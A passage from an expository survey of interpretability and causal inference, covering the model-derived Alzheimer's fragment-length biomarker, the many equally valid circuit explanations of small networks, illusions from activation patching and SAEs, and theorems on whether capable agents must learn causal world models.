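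Control can succeed in the world, too, when the theory behind it is wrong. McCormick (2026), in *Prioritize Identifying Structure, Not Complex Models, for Scientific Discovery*, gives the example of miasma, the theory that bad air causes disease. Foul surroundings did predict outbreaks, and cleaning them up often improved health, because it also removed germs. The theory was good enough for making a city healthier, but learning how disease spreads required evidence that separated the effects of bad air from those of germs. McCormick argues that anyone who claims to have found a mechanism should state the assumptions that single it out, provide tests that could distinguish it from the alternatives, or describe the alternatives that remain.

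### Fragment lengths and Alzheimer's disease

The interpretability company Goodfire and the neuroscience company Prima Mente have tried to learn about Alzheimer's disease by examining a model. Prima Mente had trained Pleiades, a 7-billion-parameter model, on human DNA sequences and on methylation, chemical marks that help regulate genes. Blood contains loose fragments of DNA, many from dying cells, and a classifier built on Pleiades uses these fragments to detect Alzheimer's. The classifier was trained on blood samples from 81 people in an Oxford University study. About half had a clinical diagnosis, and the patients and controls were well matched for age and sex.

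According to Goodfire, Prima Mente wanted to narrow down a huge number of signals that the model might be using before it tested any in the laboratory. Goodfire's *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* describes the analysis:

1. Probes could accurately read a fragment's methylation and length from the model's last layer. They were less successful at reading where in the genome it came from.
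2. The researchers trained an SAE on that layer and estimated each feature's contribution from the classifier's gradients, which measure how sensitive a prediction is to small changes. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance, and all nine correlated strongly with fragment length.
3. They then built a much simpler classifier that did not use Pleiades. They calculated seven statistics about fragment length in each of 354 regions of DNA, which gave 2,478 candidates, and kept the 11 that proved useful in at least 90 of 100 resamplings of the training data.
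4. They tested the simple classifier on 25 people from a separate group, and did the same for classifiers built from signals that earlier studies had reported.

| Information used | AUROC in the separate group | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated types of cell | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

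The first two steps are about the model. They suggest that the Alzheimer's classifier relies heavily on features that correlate with fragment length, although gradients only estimate the effect that an ablation would measure directly. These features might also carry other information.

The simple classifier provides evidence about patients because it uses measured fragment lengths and clinical diagnoses. Anyone could have made these measurements without Pleiades, but the researchers learned where to look by analyzing the model. Earlier research had linked Alzheimer's to methylation, and nobody had systematically studied fragment length in the disease. Goodfire describes this contribution as "hypothesis triage", which seems fair. Goodfire's *Life Sciences* page goes further and calls the result the "first major finding in the natural sciences" to come from reverse-engineering such a model.

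The evidence that fragment length predicts Alzheimer's better than methylation does is weak, because the test included only 25 people and the intervals overlap widely. A larger group could easily reverse the order.

Even a reliable association could have any of several causes. The disease might change how cells die and break up their DNA. Patients might be more likely to have another condition that shortens the fragments, or clinics might have handled their blood differently. Matching by age and sex makes differences in age and sex less likely explanations, but leaves the other three open. Goodfire acknowledges that its analysis cannot separate disease biology from artefacts of data collection.

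The researchers also applied their final classifier to data on Parkinson's disease, where it did no better than guessing (AUROC 0.51). They think this may mean the signal is specific to Alzheimer's. But a classifier that had learned quirks of the Alzheimer's datasets would also fail on the Parkinson's data, so a better test would compare people with different diseases whose blood was processed the same way.

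How much of this matters depends on the use. A blood test can work without anyone knowing why fragment lengths differ, provided that they differ reliably in the people who will take it. A company looking for a treatment needs to know which process changes the fragments and whether that process harms the brain. Each further question needs its own evidence:

| Question | Evidence that would help |
|---|---|
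| Does the association hold in other patients? | A larger study at several hospitals, with identical handling of blood samples |
| Does it appear before symptoms do? | Stored blood from people who later developed the disease |
| Does the disease process change fragment length? | Experiments that cause Alzheimer's-like damage in cells and measure the DNA they release |
| Does the process behind the change contribute to the disease? | Experiments that block that process and then measure the damage |

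When it published the analysis in January 2026, Goodfire reported that validation in larger groups was under way.

*FINGERS-7B* (2026) makes a more explicitly causal claim about dementia, describing its approach as "causally-motivated" and as a step towards predicting the effects of interventions. The model combines genomic, metabolic and clinical data from an international network for dementia prevention, and the paper reports patterns of gut bacteria that predict cognitive decline three to five years before symptoms, with an AUROC of 0.89. The symptoms are unlikely to have changed the bacteria, since they came later, but Alzheimer's disease begins years before its symptoms, so early disease could have. A person's diet could also affect both the bacteria and the brain. To find out whether changing the bacteria would protect anyone, researchers would have to change them in a randomly chosen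 group and follow everyone's memory for several years.

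## Whether interventions settle even what the model uses

The Alzheimer's analysis started from the claim that a classifier relies on features that correlate with fragment length. None of the positions so far rules out that experiments on a model can support claims of this kind about it. But "the model uses this" has a weak and a strong reading. The weak reading is that changing this part of the network changes the output, which one successful intervention establishes. The strong reading is that this part carries out a particular step in the process by which the network ordinarily reaches its output. To establish that, researchers also have to rule out other accounts of the process.

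We can see the gap in a network small enough to check by hand. It computes XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. It has three hidden units:

- H₁ = x₁ + x₂
- H₂ = x₁ + x₂ − 1, or 0 if that is negative
- H₃ = x₁ + x₂

The network's score is ½H₁ + ½H₃ − 2H₂, and it answers 1 if the score is above ¼.

Setting either H₁ or H₃ to 0 leaves all four answers correct, because the other unit is enough to produce them. With both at 0, the network always answers 0. Someone who ablated only one unit at a time would conclude that the network needs neither. Whether the network causally uses a unit also depends on what counts as the output. On the input (0, 1), ablating H₁ lowers the score from 1 to ½ but leaves the answer unchanged, so the network causally uses H₁ if the output is the score, but not if it is the answer.

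Language models also have backup components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier work in which researchers ablated important attention heads, the components that move information between words, and other heads compensated by contributing more. An ablation with no effect is therefore weak evidence that a model does not use a component.

### One tiny network, thousands of explanations

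A circuit is part of a network that reproduces some behaviour on its own. If we count only units, not connections, the XOR network contains three circuits that make no errors: all three units, H₁ with H₂, and H₃ with H₂.

We can also read the units in more than one way. H₁ is 0 when neither input is 1, 1 when one of them is, and 2 when both are. It computes "x₁ or x₂" if we draw a line between 0 and 1, and "x₁ and x₂" if we draw it between 1 and 2. H₃ can also be read either way, but H₂ can only be "and". In the full circuit, H₁ and H₃ can't both be "and", since no unit would then distinguish (0, 0) from (0, 1). That leaves three readings of the full circuit and one of each of the two smaller circuits, so this network has five explanations.

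Méloux, Portet and colleagues counted explanations for a network that had learned XOR using two hidden layers of three units each (*Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, 2025).

1. They listed every possible circuit, deleted everything outside it and ran what remained on test data. 85 circuits made no errors.
2. For each of these circuits, they worked forward from the inputs and listed every logic gate that fitted each unit's activations, given the gates they had already assigned to the units feeding into it. A circuit had 535.8 complete readings on average, which makes 45,543 in total.
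3. They then started from algorithms instead. They found 56 ways to build XOR from "and", "or" and "not" within the depth they allowed, and picked two to test. For each one, they searched the network for groups of units that behaved like the algorithm's intermediate variables under interchange interventions.

Both algorithms fitted perfectly, with an interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) of 100%. In total, there were 159 perfect "minimal" mappings. The restriction to minimal mappings is meant to avoid counting variants of the same mapping separately.

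Different algorithms can compute XOR through different intermediate steps. One computes "x₁ or x₂" and "x₁ and x₂", and outputs 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another computes "x₁ but not x₂" and "x₂ but not x₁", and outputs 1 if either is true. Someone studying which steps a network takes would want to know which of these algorithms it follows.

When Méloux and colleagues repeated the counts with other networks and random seeds, the totals grew quickly with network size. Going from two to five units per hidden layer raised the median number of circuit readings from 38 to 910,000, and the median number of perfect minimal mappings from 8 to 3,700. These medians exclude networks in which the search found no explanation. No network had exactly one circuit reading, and fewer than 2% had exactly one minimal mapping. The circuit figures are underestimates, because in these larger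 runs Méloux and colleagues skipped circuits that kept most of the network.

Méloux and colleagues trained networks with three units per hidden layer to compute between one and six logic gates at once. The number of explanations fell significantly as the number of gates rose to four, but they found no significant change beyond that. They had expected a fall because a network with several tasks has less spare capacity for each. This is mildly encouraging for research on language models, which have many tasks, but nobody knows whether the trend extends to them.

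They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones. They couldn't search all of it, but its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

The counts of circuits and readings are less serious than they sound. A circuit counts if it still works with the rest of the network removed, which doesn't show that the intact network runs on that circuit alone. The three circuits in our XOR network are overlapping pieces of one computation, and some of its readings differ only in how we divide the same three values. The 159 mappings are harder to dismiss because they come from interchange interventions on the whole network, the kind of evidence that was supposed to improve on probes. Under these interventions, two different algorithms scored perfectly.

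Preferring simple explanations doesn't solve the problem either. Méloux and colleagues report that neither simplicity nor sparsity could single out one explanation in their experiments, and they ask why we should reject an explanation in favor of a completely different one just because it has one more unit.

### A theorem that fits any algorithm to any network

Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for variables spread across several units, but it only considers rotations of the activations. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, asked what happens if the alignment map can be any invertible function. They proved that some map will then match any algorithm for a task to any network that solves it, with an IIA of 100%. The proof makes five assumptions:

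- **Countable inputs.** We could number the possible inputs 1, 2, 3 and so on, even if the list never ends. This is true of text and of digital images.
- **No lost information.** Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer. Sutter and colleagues prove that this holds with probability 1 for transformers with random initial weights, if we ignore rounding.
- **Every answer within reach.** At each layer, for every possible answer, some activations would make the rest of the network give it. Language models can break this rule in theory but seldom seem to in practice.
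- **Enough room.** The network has enough layers and units to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer.
- **A correct network.** The network gives the right answer to every input.

The mapping is chosen so that every coordinate identifies the whole input. For example, if a layer has two coordinates after the mapping, the activations for input 3 map to (3, 3) and those for input 7 map to (7, 7). The first two assumptions make this numbering possible. The first coordinate can then stand for any variable of any algorithm, because the input determines the variable's value.

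Copying the first coordinate from input 7 into the run on input 3 gives (7, 3). No input produces this pair, so we can have the map translate it back into any activations we like. The pair identifies the source and the base (the spare coordinate keeps the base), so we can work out what the algorithm would answer after the swap. If it would answer "no", we choose activations that make the rest of the network answer "no". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and enough of them are always unused because activations are real numbers and the inputs produce only countably many of them.

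Doing this for every possible swap gives a perfect match. The fifth assumption covers swaps that change nothing, where the network runs as usual and must give the correct output on its own.

A map like this contains a table of the algorithm's answers. The network contributes only its ability to turn activations into a "yes" or a "no", so the perfect score is not evidence of how the network reaches its own answers.

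The theorem doesn't show that anyone could find such a map in practice, so Sutter and colleagues tried to train some, using invertible neural networks as maps. Their first task was hierarchical equality, which involves comparing two pairs of objects. With rotations, IIA for two of the three algorithms they tested fell substantially in the network's third layer. The drop disappeared with the more flexible maps, so it may reflect the limits of rotations rather than where the network stores its variables. The most complex maps also reached over 80% IIA on untrained networks with random weights.

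They then tested the Pythia language models on indirect object identification, a name-prediction task. After "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to", the right answer is "Juana". Their algorithm has one variable, which represents whether the person who acts is named first or second.

| Pythia model | Learns the task? | IIA before training, flexible map | IIA after training, flexible map |
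|---|---|---|---|
| 31M and 70M parameters | No | Perfect | Lower |
| 160M and 410M parameters | Yes | Perfect | Near-perfect |

The largest of these models began to solve the task only after about 3,000 training steps. The most flexible map scored almost perfectly at every stage, including before training. Rotations scored well only once the model was fully trained, and their scores rose roughly as the model got better at the task.

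A map can succeed on a network that can't do the task, despite the fifth assumption, because that assumption is needed only for swaps that change nothing. When the source differs from the base, a flexible map can yield activations that produce the right answer, even if the network would have got both inputs wrong.

### Testing the map on new inputs

Sutter and colleagues call the map in their proof a form of extreme overfitting, and they also tested trained maps for overfitting. These maps worked on new sentences when the names had appeared in training. IIA was low when the test sentences used entirely different names, although a map that captured how the network tracks who acts should have worked for any name.

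Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem and build their reply on this kind of test. They grant that a network implements an algorithm whenever some map, however contrived, matches the two. Such a map offers real control, since it specifies how to change each variable without disturbing the others. But they deny that every implementation explains something.

On this permissive view, even the two circuits that earlier showed why probes mislead count as implementing the same algorithm. In the second circuit, flipping D₁ has no effect because D₂ computes the answer by itself. But a researcher can imitate setting B₁ to 1 in the first circuit by fixing D₁ at 1 and rewiring D₂ to output only whether the second pair matches. The second circuit then behaves exactly as the algorithm predicts, but only because the intervention replaced the way it computes its answer.

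For one network and a fixed list of inputs, Geiger, Harding and Icard see little reason to ask for more. But researchers' interests are almost never that narrow. They see a small sample of a model's behaviour and want to know what it will do elsewhere, including after further training. Suppose a child can do the equality task with shapes and faces, and we think the child compares each pair and then compares the results. We should then expect the child to manage with arrows pointing up and down too. If the child fails, we had the wrong algorithm, or at best one that covers only faces. A map that relies on a table of answers for faces gives us no basis for predicting what the child will do with arrows.

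They cite Huang and colleagues (2025), who found variables in language models using only linear maps, then used those variables to predict whether the models would succeed on altered versions of a task. One task asked whether a price lay between two numbers, and an alteration might be to give the price in Turkish lira. The variables helped predict success in cases that could defeat other methods.

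This is a good reply to the theorem, but only if the test is hard enough. The flexible maps passed a test on held-out sentences even when the language model was untrained, so held-out sentences that draw on the same names are too weak a test. Researchers could also run the same search on an untrained copy of the network. If it scores as well there, the score mostly measures the power of the search. Passing both tests still wouldn't prove that the algorithm is unique, because two algorithms can generalise equally well. XOR has only four possible inputs, so no new input could distinguish the algorithms that Méloux and colleagues found.

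Another response is to allow only linear maps. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no causal variable that a pretrained large language model stores non-linearly. But researchers have found small recurrent networks that store a sequence of symbols non-linearly, in layers of different magnitude, like an onion. Sutter and colleagues see a dilemma, because linear maps may miss some of a model's variables and flexible maps can find variables the model doesn't have. They were inclined to trust rotations because these tracked the model's growing ability more closely, but they could not justify this formally.

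### A dormant pathway

Linear maps can also mislead. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that patching a single direction can activate a pathway the network doesn't ordinarily use, making the network behave as if a variable had changed.

A network that takes a number x and returns it could have three hidden units, U₁ = x, U₂ = 0 and U₃ = x, and the output 2U₂ + U₃. The output depends on x only through U₃. U₁ is disconnected, since it varies with the input but has no effect on the output. U₂ is dormant, since it could affect the output but is 0 on every input.

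Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5. A direction that mixes U₁ and U₂ equally corresponds to their sum. Patching it sets the sum to its source value, 5, and leaves the difference U₁ − U₂ at 1, so U₁ becomes 3 and U₂ becomes 2.

| Copied from the source | U₁, U₂, U₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| U₁ | 5, 0, 1 | 1 |
| U₂ | 1, 0, 1 | 1 |
| The sum U₁ + U₂ | 3, 2, 1 | 5 |
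| U₃ | 1, 0, 5 | 5 |
| All three units | 5, 0, 5 | 5 |

Patching the sum works for every base and source, so its IIA is 100%, the same as for U₃. Yet neither U₁ nor U₂ contributes to the output when the network runs normally. The sum varies because the disconnected unit does, and patching the sum changes the output through the dormant unit.

Makelov and colleagues expect this problem to be common in the hidden layers of a transformer's multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), the blocks that process each word separately. Many directions in these layers have no effect on later computation, so a disconnected direction is easy to find. On the name-prediction task, they used DAS to find a direction in an MLP layer that seemed to hold the positions of the names, although an earlier analysis had found that this layer contributes almost nothing. They consider patching less prone to the illusion in the residual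 stream, the running total to which each component adds its output, and they found a direction there that passed further tests of its role.

The same mathematics may explain why, as Hase and colleagues found, editing a fact in one layer of a model works whether or not that layer stores the fact. Such an edit makes a small change to the layer's weights, for example so that the model places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. Makelov and colleagues show that patching one direction is roughly equivalent to an edit of this kind, so an edit can succeed by activating a dormant pathway. A successful edit is therefore poor evidence of where the model stores a fact.

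Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including some of the developers of DAS, disputed this interpretation in 2024. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu and colleagues argued that explanations found with DAS are useful because they still let people predict and manipulate the model. Sutter and colleagues report two further arguments from Wu and colleagues, that the supposed illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating a method and that they depend on the definition of causality.

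The point about definitions has some merit, because we could also describe the small network as having two active pathways, one through the sum U₁ + U₂ and one through the difference U₁ − U₂, whose effects always cancel. Patching the sum raises the output by 4, and patching the difference lowers it by 4. On that description, the sum does carry the variable. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge this view but find it implausible for language models, because nearly every MLP layer between two communicating components would then contain a pair of canceling pathways.

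Whether the argument from usefulness holds depends on what the patch is for. Someone who only wants the output to be 5 can patch either the sum or U₃. But suppose an engineer notices that U₂ is always 0 and removes it to save memory. The network's ordinary behaviour stays the same and patching U₃ still works, but patching the sum now does nothing. Someone who thought the network relied on the sum would have predicted that removing U₂ would damage it. A similar experiment can serve as a practical check, in which researchers hold dormant directions at their usual values and see whether the patch still works.

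### When a part has more effect than the whole

Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, examined a related problem, where patching a learned direction moves the output further than patching the entire activation vector. On CausalGym, a benchmark of linguistic tasks, the median score for DAS is two to three times that of patching the whole vector. If these scores measured what the network itself does, the direction would be contributing more than the whole vector that contains it.

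Tanyel and Ayvaz proved that if we split an activation vector into perpendicular parts, the effects of patching the parts approximately add up to the effect of patching the whole. Patching one part can therefore have a larger effect than patching the whole only if patching the remaining parts moves the output in the opposite direction.

In the small network, the effects of the parts add exactly to the effect of the whole. Patching everything raises the output by 4. Patching only the total U₁ + U₂ + U₃, while keeping the differences between the units fixed, raises the total from 2 to 10. Each unit gains 8/3, and the output rises by 8, to 9. The rest of the vector therefore has an effect of −4. A method that rewards larger effects will prefer the direction of the total to U₃, even though U₃ alone produces the full rise of 4.

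DAS usually has such an objective, because it trains the direction to make the source's answer as probable as possible. Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the objective, training the direction to match the effect of replacing the whole input. Just before the output, patching the whole vector has exactly that effect, and there the new objective removed most of the excess across fourteen models. Inside the networks, the usual version of DAS had a larger effect than patching the whole vector at most places, including some where patching the whole vector had no significant effect. IIA can hide these differences because it measures only whether the output changed to the right answer, not how far it moved.

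DAS also beat the whole vector on the MIB benchmark, but that result is less suspicious. On MIB, the goal is to change one fact about a city while keeping the others the same, so we should expect a good method to beat the whole vector. The comparison Tanyel and Ayvaz propose applies when the goal is to make the model answer as it would for the source.

### Activations that no input produces

No input could have produced the patched states (3, 2, 1) and (11/3, 8/3, 11/3), because U₂ is always 0 in ordinary runs. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* finds that many kinds of intervention push activations outside the range a network reaches by itself, and that researchers often assume without testing that activations stay within that range.

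Such activations can be harmless or harmful, depending on what the network does with them. Setting U₁ to 1,000 produces a very strange state, but no later computation uses U₁. Setting U₂ to 2 looks like a much smaller change, but it activates the dormant pathway. So an activation's distance from normal activations does not reliably indicate how harmful it is.

We also cannot reject every intervention that leaves the normal range. Patching U₃ alone gives (1, 0, 5), which no input produces either, since U₁ and U₃ are always equal. Yet this is the patch that correctly identifies how the network works. Interventions are often meant to separate variables that normally move together, and doing so necessarily creates unusual combinations.

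To reduce this problem, *Addressing divergent representations* adds a term to the training of the alignment map that keeps patched activations closer to natural ones. A version aimed at the causally relevant part of the activations could improve results on unfamiliar inputs, but the tests used synthetic tasks. In a large model, where nobody knows every pathway, staying near natural activations lowers the risk of activating a normally inactive pathway but does not rule it out.

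### Features that change with the dictionary

Researchers who use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't choose an algorithm in advance, but they do choose the dictionary size, which is the number of features the SAE may learn. Leask and colleagues reported in 2025 that the features change with dictionary size.

Suppose, for example, that a classifier of restaurant reviews represents a complaint about slow service as (1, 0.2), a complaint about rude service as (1, −0.2), and a review with both complaints as their sum, (2, 0).

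- An SAE with one feature does best with the direction (1, 0). It is active on all three kinds of review, so we might call it "bad service".
- With two features, the SAE can give slow and rude service one direction each and reconstruct everything perfectly.
- With three features, it can add one for reviews that contain both complaints. These reviews then need one active feature instead of two, which the sparsity penalty rewards.

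The third feature has the direction (1, 0), the same as "bad service" in the smallest dictionary, but it's active only when the service was both slow and rude. Nothing in the classifier has changed. Ablating a feature from any of these dictionaries could change the predicted rating, so we could not use interventions to determine which dictionary lists the classifier's own variables.

Dictionary size is not the only problem with SAEs. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes challenges that include duplicate features, features that split or absorb one another, and features that vary with the random seed. A claim that a model uses an SAE feature should therefore name the SAE, and is more convincing if a similar feature appears in SAEs with other dictionary sizes and seeds.

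### Many circuits with one mechanism

Finding many circuits doesn't always mean there are many candidate mechanisms. Bayat Makou and colleagues studied a copying task in five Pythia models, from 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. After a sequence such as A B C D … A B C, the model should predict D. They varied only how common the words were in Pythia's training data, using four frequency bands and a mixed control group. An automated method removed connections that made little difference to the output. Three runs for each of the five word groups in each model gave 75 circuits.

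The circuits looked specialised. Those for different bands contained different connections, and those for rare words were larger. If we judged by structure alone, we might conclude that the models copy rare and common words in different ways. Three further results count against this:

- The connections that appeared only in one band's circuit also helped with words from other bands.
- In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance.
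- Interchange interventions showed that activations from one band could replace those from another.

Repeated runs on the same band also produced different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the method samples from an equivalence class of circuits.

The tests could have missed a real difference, so the researchers tried them on small transformers that had learned two separate rules, copying from the prompt when given one cue and answering from memory when given the other. The tests detected the difference in six models where ablations had already confirmed that the rules relied on different components. They could still have missed very small differences between the bands, or differences in the features inside a component.

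These results make non-uniqueness less alarming in one respect: if 75 circuits share a core and their activations are interchangeable, researchers can study the core without deciding which circuit is right. But "one mechanism" here means that the models showed no reliable sign of handling rare and common words differently. The experiments don't identify the copying algorithm, since two algorithms could still fit the core equally well.

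Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, try to determine whether two models share an interpretation without specifying the algorithm. They make variants of each model by altering components that seem irrelevant to the task, then measure how well a linear function can turn one model's activations into another's. The score is 1 if a model's variants resemble the other model as much as they resemble the original, and 0 if they always resemble the original more.

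Sun and Toneva first tested this where they knew the answer. They wrote six algorithms for checking whether ten numbers are a rearrangement of 1 to 10, built each into a transformer, and made 100 variants of each. Four of the algorithms sort the numbers and two count them. Pairs of models with the same algorithm scored high. Pairs with different sorting algorithms averaged 0.43, and pairs of one sorting model and one counting model averaged 0.01.

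Sun and Toneva then turned to the name-prediction task. Earlier studies had found that two GPT-2 models share one circuit for it and that Pythia models share another. The scores fitted this, averaging 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. A few pairs from different families scored higher than expected, and the researchers could only guess why.

This approach could save a lot of work, since an explanation of a small model might carry over to a large one. But it doesn't solve the problem of non-uniqueness. Researchers must know which components are irrelevant before they can make the variants, and for the language models, Sun and Toneva took this information from published circuits. A high score also doesn't show which explanation the two models share.

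### Which claims about use survive

How much evidence a claim needs depends on how much it asserts about the network's ordinary process.

| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| Changing these activations changes the output | One intervention, with the inputs and the measure of output stated |
| The network needs this component for these inputs | Ablations, including joint ablations of possible backups |
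| This direction carries the variable in ordinary runs | The patch still works with dormant directions held at their usual values, and on new kinds of input |
| The network follows this algorithm | The same for every variable, with a restricted class of maps, a much lower score on an untrained copy, and tests of rival algorithms |
| No other algorithm fits | A search of every alternative |

Nothing in this section undermines the first two claims, and most practical uses of steering need only the first. The third can still hold in a particular case, but a high IIA is not enough to establish it. The fourth always depends on which rivals and maps researchers have tried. The last claim requires a search that is feasible only in tiny networks, where researchers nearly always found more than one explanation.

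By this standard, the earlier finding that a trained network solves hierarchical equality by comparing each pair is fairly strong. The map was only a rotation, and when Sutter and colleagues repeated the experiment, simple maps scored better as training progressed, as we would expect if they reflected something the network had learned. But nobody has shown that comparing each pair is the only algorithm that would pass.

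## Theorems on whether good prediction requires recovering the data's causes

Different causes can produce the same data, just as different algorithms can fit the same network. Some researchers expect this ambiguity about causes to shrink as models improve. They think a model that succeeds at enough tasks must have learned how its data came about, because nothing simpler would be good enough. If they are right, the representations a very capable model uses would largely match the causes of its data.

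An early version of this idea appeared in 1970, when Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published a theorem titled *Every good regulator of a system must be a model of that system*. They proved much less than the title states. Under strong assumptions, they showed that the best regulator responds to a given state in the same way each time, so even a regulator that did the same thing in every state could count as a "model".

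Recent theorems are much stronger, and developers already cite them. *Qwen-AgentWorld* (2026), a paper on language models that simulate the environments AI agents work in, cites a 2025 theorem as proof that general-purpose agents need world models.

### Bets that reveal causes

Richens and Everitt (2024) proved in *Robust agents learn causal world models* that any agent that adapts well to a large enough set of changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of that environment. The environment is a set of variables that affect one another. The agent, which may observe some of these variables, makes a decision and receives a score (its utility) that depends on the decision and the variables. The theorem assumes that the decision does not affect the variables that determine the score, just as a medical classifier's label does not change the patient.

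The changes, or shifts, are interventions that transform a variable's value without regard to any other variable. An intervention might fix a room's noise at "loud", raise it by a set amount, or swap loud and quiet. A shift can also be a random choice between such interventions. Interventions ignore other variables to avoid assuming the causal structure in advance. For example, a rule that made the room loud whenever a diner was unhappy would create a causal loop if noise upset diners. The agent knows which shift has occurred but cannot practise under it. Its regret is how far its expected score falls below the best expected score under that shift.

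A made-up restaurant example shows how an agent's decisions can reveal causes. Half of all evenings are loud. Diners are unhappy on 90% of loud evenings and 30% of quiet ones, or 60% overall. This could be because noise upsets diners or because unhappy diners make noise. An agent bets on whether a diner is unhappy, scoring 1 if right and 0 if wrong.

1. A researcher tells the agent that the owner will make the room loud with probability q, and will otherwise make sure that the diner is happy.
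2. Let p be the chance that a diner is unhappy after the owner makes the room loud. The diner is then unhappy with probability qp, so the best bet switches from "happy" to "unhappy" when qp reaches ½.
3. The researcher finds the q at which the agent switches and calculates p = 1/(2q).
4. The researcher does the same for a quiet room, if necessary with a lottery that otherwise makes the diner unhappy.

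| | If noise upsets diners | If unhappy diners make noise |
|---|---|---|
| Diners unhappy after the owner makes the room loud | 90% | 60% |
| Value of q at which the best bet switches | 0.56 | 0.83 |
| Diners unhappy after the owner makes the room quiet | 30% | 60% |

The agent's bets contain the causal model in the sense that a researcher who knows the variables and the scoring rule can calculate the model from the bets. The full proof does this calculation for each variable that affects the score, holding the others fixed, and recovers the whole causal graph with its probabilities.

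With zero regret, the recovery is exact for almost all environments. The exceptions are finely balanced cases, such as a variable that changes the spread of the score but never its average, and so never changes the best decision. If regret is small, the possible error in the probabilities grows in proportion to it, and the researcher may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also prove the converse, that an approximately correct causal model is enough to work out low-regret decisions.

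### Why one dataset is not enough

An agent that bets only on evenings when no one intervenes can do as well as possible without any of this knowledge. If it hears the noise level, it should bet "unhappy" on loud evenings and "happy" on quiet ones, whichever way the causation runs. The direction of causation changes the best bet only when someone intervenes.

Undisturbed records alone therefore cannot guarantee a robust agent. Richens and Everitt draw this conclusion because adapting to shifts implicitly requires discovering causes, which cannot be identified from the joint distribution of features and labels without further assumptions. A little information from shifted conditions can help. If the owner cheers diners up and the room becomes quieter, sound meter readings would be enough to show that mood affects noise. The theorem is consistent with the argument that data can leave their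 causes undetermined, because it describes what a robust agent must have learned and leaves open whether the agent could have learned it from a particular dataset.

The theorem is also hard to apply in practice because it requires low regret after interventions on all the relevant variables, including ones the agent never observes. To check that an agent bets well after the owner makes the room loud, someone has to make rooms loud and count the unhappy diners, which would itself reveal the effect of noise. Richens and Everitt are more hopeful and suggest that agents could become a powerful resource for causal discovery. This could work if agents that succeed under tested shifts also tend to succeed under untested ones, but the theorem doesn't show that they do. Richens and Everitt also expect, but don't prove, that agents that handle fewer shifts would reveal part of the causal model.

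### Agents that pursue many goals

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) varies the agent's goals and keeps the environment the same. The agent now acts on its environment, which has a finite number of states. It always sees the current state, and each action leads to other states with fixed probabilities. Richens and colleagues call these transition probabilities a world model.

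A goal is a sequence of up to n steps to achieve in order, or a choice between such sequences. The agent has failure rate δ if its chance of achieving any of these goals is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. Richens and colleagues prove that its policy (the rule that gives its action for each history and goal) then determines every transition probability P with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

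For P = ½ and an agent that always does as well as possible, the error is at most 0.1 if n is 51 and at most 0.05 if n is 201. An agent with a failure rate of ½ must handle goals of 101 steps to guarantee an error of at most 0.1.

Richens and colleagues extract the probabilities by giving the agent either-or goals. Suppose a robot must commit in advance to a repair working either at most three times in ten attempts or at least four times. A robot that chooses well will pick the first option if the repair's success rate is below about 35%, and the second if it is higher. Repeating the test with other numbers narrows the range of possible success rates. Richens and colleagues also show that the probabilities cannot be recovered from goals that concern only the next state, by constructing an agent that is optimal for all such goals whatever the transition probabilities are.

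In a simulated environment with 20 states and five actions, every trained agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. The extracted probabilities were still accurate on average, and their accuracy improved as the agents mastered longer goals.

This kind of world model leaves out some causes. If two variables change in the same time step, the transition probabilities are almost always compatible with either one causing the other. An agent can therefore pursue every goal perfectly without knowing whether noise affects mood or mood affects noise within the same evening. Adapting to interventions on the environment requires more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in it.

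The proof also doesn't show that the agent uses the world model. Richens and colleagues recover the model from the agent's behaviour, not its activations, and say that they are not trying to recover the model the agent acts on. A table listing the best action for every history and goal would satisfy the theorem, although none of its entries would represent a transition probability. The theorem does guarantee that the recovered model matches the world, which patching experiments don't show even when they show that a network uses a representation.

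Richens and colleagues warn that using interventions to show that an agent has a world model risks circular reasoning. In such experiments, researchers edit a representation and require the agent to behave as if the world had changed. Richens and colleagues argue that this amounts to assuming the agent copes well with interventions, and by the 2024 theorem, such an agent already has a causal model. The warning applies less if researchers run a test that could show the agent's behaviour does not adapt.

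The 2025 proof covers only agents that observe their whole environment and never choose at random. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) addresses this gap, and *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) concerns robust decisions under uncertainty.

### Agreement between trained models

Most classifiers and language models learn to predict a label or the next token (a word or part of one). They do not pursue goals or receive descriptions of interventions, so we need different theorems for them.

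Such networks usually compute a representation f(x) of the input, have a weight vector g(y) for each possible output y, and give y a probability proportional to exp(f(x) · g(y)). Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020) proved in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* that if two networks of this form always give the same probabilities, their representations are the same up to an invertible linear map.

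The proof is short. In each network, the logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of outputs y and y₀ is f(x) · (g(y) − g(y₀)). If networks 1 and 2 give the same probabilities, then

f₁(x) · (g₁(y) − g₁(y₀)) = f₂(x) · (g₂(y) − g₂(y₀)).

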